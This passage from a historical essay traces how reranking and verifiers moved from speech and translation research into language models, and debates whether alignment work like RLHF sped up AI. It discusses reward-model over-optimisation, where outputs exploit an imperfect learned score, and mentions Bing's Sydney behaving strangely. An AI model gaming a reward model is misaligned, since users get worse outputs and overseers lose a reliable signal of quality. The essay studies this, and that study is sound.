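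Choosing among candidates with a second scorer has had even more names. Speech researchers called it rescoring, and translation researchers usually called it reranking. Nichols and colleagues called it "sample-and-rank", Cobbe and colleagues "verification", and Nakano and colleagues "rejection sampling" or "best-of-n". New names make older work harder to find, but they can't be the whole explanation here, because Lee and colleagues still used "reranking" in the title of their 2021 translation paper.

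### People who worked in both fields

Quoc Le is the clearest personal link between translation and language models. Le co-wrote the 2014 paper in which Sutskever and colleagues rescored translations, the 2020 paper on Google's chatbot Meena, and later the self-consistency paper. Meena sampled several replies and kept the most probable one, a method that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for self-consistency. So at least one of the eight people behind self-consistency had seen the benefits of choosing from an N-best list, though this doesn't show that Le suggested the vote or connected it with the earlier work.

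The links between translation and the verifier are weaker. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2021, but he did not co-write the verifier paper and is not named in its acknowledgements. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote both the verifier paper and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a network first tested on translation. He would have encountered beam search regularly in that work, but not necessarily reranking.

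Leo Gao co-wrote the storytelling paper and gave feedback on the verifier paper. In 2022, Gao was also the lead author of the study that produced the over-optimisation formula, written with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who had both worked on the verifier. These connections are good evidence that sample-and-rank passed from one language-model project to another, though not conclusive, because Gao may have commented only after the verifier was finished. They don't show where the idea came from before that, since the storytelling paper cites no earlier rerankers.

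### Where the mathematics is the same

The equivalence between self-consistency and MBR decoding is only one of several. Another concerns the training of reward models. Stiennon and colleagues train theirs to give a higher score r to the summary that a person preferred, by minimising

Loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The log-linear reranker that Roark and colleagues trained for speech in 2004 turns the scores F of all the candidates into probabilities and raises the probability of the best one. With only two candidates, that probability is

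exp(F₁) / (exp(F₁) + exp(F₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F₁ − F₂))) = σ(F₁ − F₂)

The formula's negative logarithm is exactly the reward model's loss. With ten candidates, it is the loss that Nichols and colleagues used for story continuations. This is not evidence of copying, because the formula is standard in statistics and is also used to predict chess results from players' Elo ratings. Nakano and colleagues describe their reward scores as Elo scores.

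Weighted sums of scores also came back in a different form. Stiennon and colleagues mostly used their reward model to train the generator, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. If P(y) is the original model's probability for summary y, the ideal result of this training is a model with

log π(y) = log P(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a log-linear model with two features, the generator's log probability and the reward, like those that Och and Ney proposed for translation in 2002. Suppose two summaries have original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the second one point higher. With β = 1, the second summary's probability rises to 0.64, and with β = 5 only to 0.45. The penalty therefore does the same job as the weights that speech researchers tuned on separate data.

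The weighted vote that Li and colleagues proposed in 2022 fits the same pattern. An answer's total is the number of solutions that reach it, n, times their average verifier score, s. Taking logarithms gives log n + log s, which weights the two terms equally. Up to a constant, log n estimates the generator's log probability for the answer, while log s comes from the verifier. Speech researchers would have tuned the weights, and they could be tuned here too.

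Rediscovering a method can also add to what is known about it. Bertsch and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Kobayashi that collects outputs from several models and picks the one most similar to the rest. This is MBR decoding, but Kobayashi derived it from kernel density estimation, a statistical technique for finding where data points cluster. This derivation made it possible to use error bounds from statistics.

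### The ideas compared

| Idea | Earlier example | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scorer for finished candidates | BBN's N-best lists, 1989 | Reinvented, or common knowledge | No citations of N-best work; Stiennon and colleagues credit search ranking |
| Weighted combination of scores | Ostendorf and colleagues, 1991 | Reinvented | Same mathematics, no known link |
| Training on the generator's errors | Rayner and colleagues, 1994 | Reinvented | No citations; Cobbe and colleagues omit the usual data split |
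| Oracle bound | Chow and Schwartz, 1989 | Reinvented | Came to verifiers by way of programming tests |
| Consensus choice | Stolcke and colleagues, 1997 | Reinvented for final answers, inherited for programs | Same mathematics; Shi and colleagues cite the speech and translation work |
| Exploitation of an imperfect score | Kubala and colleagues, 1992 | Reinvented; the formula is new | Stiennon and colleagues cite summarisation and robotics |
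| Labels from final answers | Exact match with a transcript, 1994 | New to reranking | Already in use for mathematics problems |
| Labels for single steps | Translation metrics trained on marked errors | New to reranking | Earlier rerankers learned from whole candidates |
| One pretrained model in both roles | None close | New | Depends on general pretraining |

The classification of the second scorer is the least certain. By the strict test it counts as reinvented, because nobody has documented a link to N-best lists. But Wang and colleagues called reranking common without citing anything older than 2020, which suggests that many researchers had absorbed the idea without knowing or caring where it came from. If Cobbe and colleagues learned it that way, they inherited it, but their references would look the same as if they had reinvented it.

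Practical details can help separate these possibilities, because someone who learns a method from the earlier papers usually picks up their warnings too. Collins, Roark and their colleagues kept the generator's training data separate from the reranker's. Cobbe and colleagues didn't, which suggests they hadn't worked from the reranking papers, though they had only about 7,500 problems and may have been reluctant to split them. Nakano and colleagues, six of whom also worked on the Cobbe paper, had far more questions and used separate ones for the generator and the reward model.

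The verifier paper probably took the oracle bound from research on generating programs. Earlier in 2021, Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek, Heewoo Jun and others at OpenAI had measured how often at least one of k sampled programs passes its tests, which they called "pass@k". Those three also worked on the verifier, and the verifier paper reports the same measure for mathematics as "test@N". But anyone who samples many answers and can check them is likely to think of this measure, so its use in both projects is weak evidence of inheritance.

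Two groups arrived at nearly the same consensus method within about a month of each other. Shi and colleagues inherited the idea from MBR decoding, while Wang and colleagues reinvented it, starting from the agreement between different lines of reasoning.

The idea of over-optimisation has a documented source outside speech recognition and machine translation. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising hard against an early reward model eventually made its scores negatively correlated with people's preferences. They cite a 2017 summarisation study, in which higher ROUGE scores didn't reliably mean better summaries, and a 2019 robotics study that found similar behaviour in learned rewards. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with their reward models. Cobbe and colleagues cite no precedent for their verifier's decline on long lists.

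Labels derived from final answers are new to reranking but not to research on mathematics problems. A 2014 system by Kushman and colleagues could learn to solve algebra problems from the final answers alone, without the equations. Cobbe and colleagues cite it, as do Shen and colleagues. Nate Kushman, its lead author, later co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 comparison of outcome and process verifiers. These connections make the evidence that verifiers inherited this idea stronger than the evidence for anything they share with speech recognition.

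Using one pretrained model as both generator and scorer was already spreading before the verifier. Stiennon and colleagues started their reward model from the same fine-tuned model as their generator, and Nichols and colleagues used GPT-2 for both roles. Earlier researchers had little reason to do this, because their rerankers needed a scorer with information that the generator lacked. A large language model learns a great deal about language and arithmetic in pretraining, so a copy of it can learn to grade solutions from fairly few examples.

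## What the history implies for crediting alignment research

Speech, parsing and translation researchers were using trained scorers to choose from lists of candidate outputs long before OpenAI built its verifier, so alignment researchers were not the first to have that idea. But people who argue about credit often mean something other than priority. A group has priority if it had an idea before anyone else, and influence if later researchers learned the idea from its work. It made a difference if the idea, or the benefit from it, would otherwise have arrived much later.

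A scientist can make a discovery first without influencing the people who make it later. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. BBN's position is similar, because it had N-best lists in 1989 but nobody has traced a link from them to language-model verifiers.

### Would someone else have done it?

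The sociologist Robert Merton studied how often scientists make the same discovery independently. He called these cases "multiples" and included those in which someone unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed nearly 150 multiples in 1922. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) mentions the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at nearly the same time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

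A list of discoveries that more than one person made independently can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. It also doesn't show how much later each discovery would have come without the first discoverer, and that delay matters a great deal in a field that moves as fast as AI.

For verifiers, though, other groups developed similar ideas at about the same time. Jianhao Shen and colleagues published their equation ranker in the same year as OpenAI's verifier, and Honda's storytelling ranker had appeared the year before. If OpenAI hadn't built its verifier, another group would probably have shown something similar within a year or two. That result might have attracted less attention, since Shen's system wrote only bare formulas and its gains were modest.

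### The dispute over human feedback

Most published arguments about alignment research and capability concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not verifiers. RLHF means training the generator against a reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries and OpenAI later did for ChatGPT.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities at both companies and at Anthropic. His examples include RLHF, the scaling-up of GPT-2 and GPT-3, WebGPT, and the early chatbots at DeepMind and Anthropic, but not OpenAI's verifier. He concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capability research has lost most of its meaning, but he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

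Ngo quotes and disputes Paul Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano argues that researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could study harder alignment problems, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He also thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations.

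Against this last point, Ngo cites OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which, as Ngo reads the results, OpenAI had already trained on human-written examples. Beth Barnes objected that the small model's advantage is probably inflated because it had trained on the raters' preferences. (Translation metrics have the same problem when they are used to grade outputs they helped select.) Ngo later accepted that correcting for this could reduce the advantage a lot. Ngo's other example is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had no RLHF and often behaved strangely, though poor training data could also explain its behavior.

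Several people have guessed how much later powerful AI would arrive if some of this work had never happened:

| Who made the guess | What they imagine removing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Oliver Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's essay | Everything the AI safety community did to speed up AI | 2–4 years at most |

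Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. None of these figures comes from a measurement. They are mainly useful for showing that most of the disagreement is about how much money and competition followed from ChatGPT, which the history of reranking can't settle.

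Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even small speed-ups matter because, if progress is exponential, a small early improvement leads to a large difference later. That is true of the level of capability, but less so of the date each level is reached. Suppose capability doubles every year and a piece of research raises it by 10%. The gap in capability keeps growing, but each later level arrives only about 50 days sooner (log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 years). The effect on dates would be larger if the early improvement attracted investment, as Habryka believes ChatGPT did.

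It could also be smaller. Christiano argues that holding back RLHF would have created an "overhang", a backlog of easy improvements that people would later have made all at once. Ngo replies that people can use this argument to justify speeding up almost anything, and that safety researchers have used it for algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI. If every input speeds up, none is left to slow progress later.

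Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, agreed in a reply to Ngo that alignment progress speeds up commercialisation, and called this basically inevitable. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so fixing them makes the products more useful. Marks therefore doesn't consider the acceleration of capability a decisive objection to alignment work, and wants a more careful account of the good that work did. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treats the overlap between alignment and capability as an opportunity. An "alignment tax" is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer, and it is negative if the safer system also performs better. The essay's main example is RLHF.

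*Safetywashing* (2024) tried to measure this overlap. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that many of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability and training compute. One of its authors told Ngo that this was true of about half of the benchmarks tested, including those for alignment with human preferences. *Safetywashing* proposes that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress. By that standard, the 2021 verifier was capability research, since its authors judged it by the share of mathematics problems it solved.

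### Scorers trained on human preferences

Alignment research has a better claim to some of the work around the verifier. The influence of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model is easy to trace, although it wasn't the first scorer to learn from human judgements. WebGPT built on the reward model, and ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, as Ngo understands it. A researcher who was around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

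The people involved also gave alignment as a reason. Anthropic wrote that its first paper, on a general language assistant, "was motivated by the problem of technical AI alignment". Ngo objects that Anthropic was creating a new kind of capable assistant so that it would have something to align. Ngo remembers John Schulman arguing at OpenAI that WebGPT was an alignment project because models that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, including Jacob Hilton. Schulman and Hilton had both worked on the verifier, so some of its authors may have cared about alignment, but that doesn't make alignment the reason for it.

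It is harder to say whether RLHF would have arrived soon without alignment researchers. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all built chatbots or similar systems with it by 2022, but the three groups weren't independent enough for this to be a clear example of one of Merton's multiples. Geoffrey Irving had started OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback before moving to DeepMind, where he led the development of its chatbot Sparrow, and people from OpenAI had founded Anthropic. As Ngo points out, these researchers justified their work partly by saying that someone else would do it anyway, but that person would most likely have been another alignment researcher.

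DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, didn't expect Sparrow to work because "just using RL seemed too easy". His doubt is evidence that the method wasn't obvious even to people with the resources to try it. But Honda's researchers trained a ranker on human choices for a storytelling game with no apparent link to alignment. The idea of learning from preferences would probably have spread without alignment researchers, but companies might not have used it to train their largest models as early as they did.

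*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, doubts that the community could have held the field back. It notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a combined index of benchmarks in July 2024, and that xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 a year later. But Meta and xAI could learn from the products and published methods of Anthropic and OpenAI. They might have reached the same level without that help, but their quick progress doesn't show how long it would have taken.

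### Supervision of reasoning steps

Alignment research has a reasonable claim to have been first to develop verifiers that judge individual steps. Translation metrics had already been trained on errors that experts marked, but those were faults in the finished text. A faulty reasoning step can still lead to the right answer, and DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to catch such steps partly for safety reasons.

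The case that alignment research made a difference is weaker. Li and colleagues published their "step-aware verifier" in 2022, the same year DeepMind compared step and outcome labels, and their stated goal, in the paper's title, was to make language models "better reasoners". Anyone who wants more correct answers has a reason to look for the step where a solution goes wrong. OpenAI's large collection of human step labels took much more effort and might not have appeared so soon without the safety motive, but later methods replaced such labels with automatic ones.

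DeepMind also counted how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning. This measure separates the safety goal from general progress better than accuracy does, because a model could solve more problems without improving on it. Most later work on step verifiers reports only accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much safety benefit came with the gain in capability.

### Measured over-optimisation

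Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, praised OpenAI's researchers for realising that optimising against a reward model breaks down if pushed too far, and then measuring how far. In a remark relayed under Ngo's essay, he called this "Unprecedented back then", referring to OpenAI's summarisation paper, almost certainly the one by Stiennon and colleagues.

That isn't literally true, because BBN's 1992 tests with longer lists and Koehn and Knowles's 2017 tests with wider beams had both increased selection on an imperfect score and compared the results with an outside measure of quality. But neither score had been learned from human preferences. Yudkowsky also valued that the researchers had thought in advance about what might break.

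The formula that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 is more plausibly new, because it predicted the decline well beyond the list lengths used to fit it. It also does fairly well by the standard of *Safetywashing*, since a more capable generator didn't solve the problem. Larger reward models did help, though, so the problem isn't fully separate from scale.

A researcher who studied this problem on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team told Ngo that he no longer believed the original argument for how the work would help alignment, but was still confident that it hadn't contributed to capabilities. The claim about capabilities may be slightly too strong, since a developer who knows where quality peaks can select more aggressively without passing the peak. Even so, this is the clearest case of alignment research that added to knowledge about reranking without mainly improving models' task performance.

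### Why language models took up reranking so late

There is a good argument against giving the older fields most of the credit for verifiers. BBN published its N-best algorithm in 1989, but for the next three decades the groups building large language models made little use of trained rerankers for mathematics, until OpenAI reported that one gave a gain equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. Showing that a neglected method is worth using is an important contribution, even if the idea is old.

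Merton noticed the same problem with the study of multiple discoveries. People had been rediscovering the subject for centuries, but hardly anyone had built on it, as though it were "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". Crediting only the first person to have an idea would overlook the person who finally develops it.

Reranking works only if the generator is sometimes right. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 independent attempts, a list of 100 attempts contains a correct solution only about 1% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would almost always fail. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the list contains a correct solution about 63% of the time. A generator can therefore become very useful for reranking while its accuracy on a single attempt is still only 1%.

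Speech recognisers produced usable candidate lists by 1989, and researchers started reranking them straight away. Translation researchers did the same once their systems produced usable lists. Language models couldn't write workable solutions to varied mathematics problems until much later. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and OpenAI's verifier in 2021, so the delay that needs explaining is closer to one year than to the roughly thirty years since reranking began in speech recognition.

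The scorer also depended on better models, since OpenAI's verifier relied on what its underlying model had learned in pretraining. A group that tried the same method with the language models of 2010 would have lacked both good candidates and a good way to recognise them.

This reply explains most of the delay, but the verifier's success was not automatic. Someone had to commission thousands of problems, generate hundreds of thousands of solutions and run the comparison at several model sizes. In 2021 few organisations had models as large as GPT-3, so Merton's condition that many researchers should be working on the problem held only in part. The OpenAI team deserves credit for this work, but alignment research shares that credit only if alignment is why the team built the verifier. Its design more likely came from earlier language-model projects and reinforcement learning, and possibly from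 search in games.

### What translation researchers found about exploited scores

Alignment researchers could have learned more from machine translation research than they seem to have. Freitag and colleagues had asked professional translators to judge the effects of over-optimisation before Gao and colleagues studied it with a reward model in place of human raters. Freitag's test was smaller and produced no general formula, but it measured what people thought of the translations.

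Reranking research showed that checking a metric with a second metric may not expose the first one's faults. Developers who test a reward model with another trained on similar human ratings face the same risk. They could use Amrhein and Sennrich's method of finding a metric's faults by examining the outputs it selects.

Alignment research does not owe these findings to the influence of translation research. Stiennon and colleagues published their result in 2020, before both translation experiments. The two fields were studying the same problem at about the same time, mostly without citing each other. Translation researchers were first to report some of the findings about faults shared between metrics, and alignment researchers were first to report the formula.
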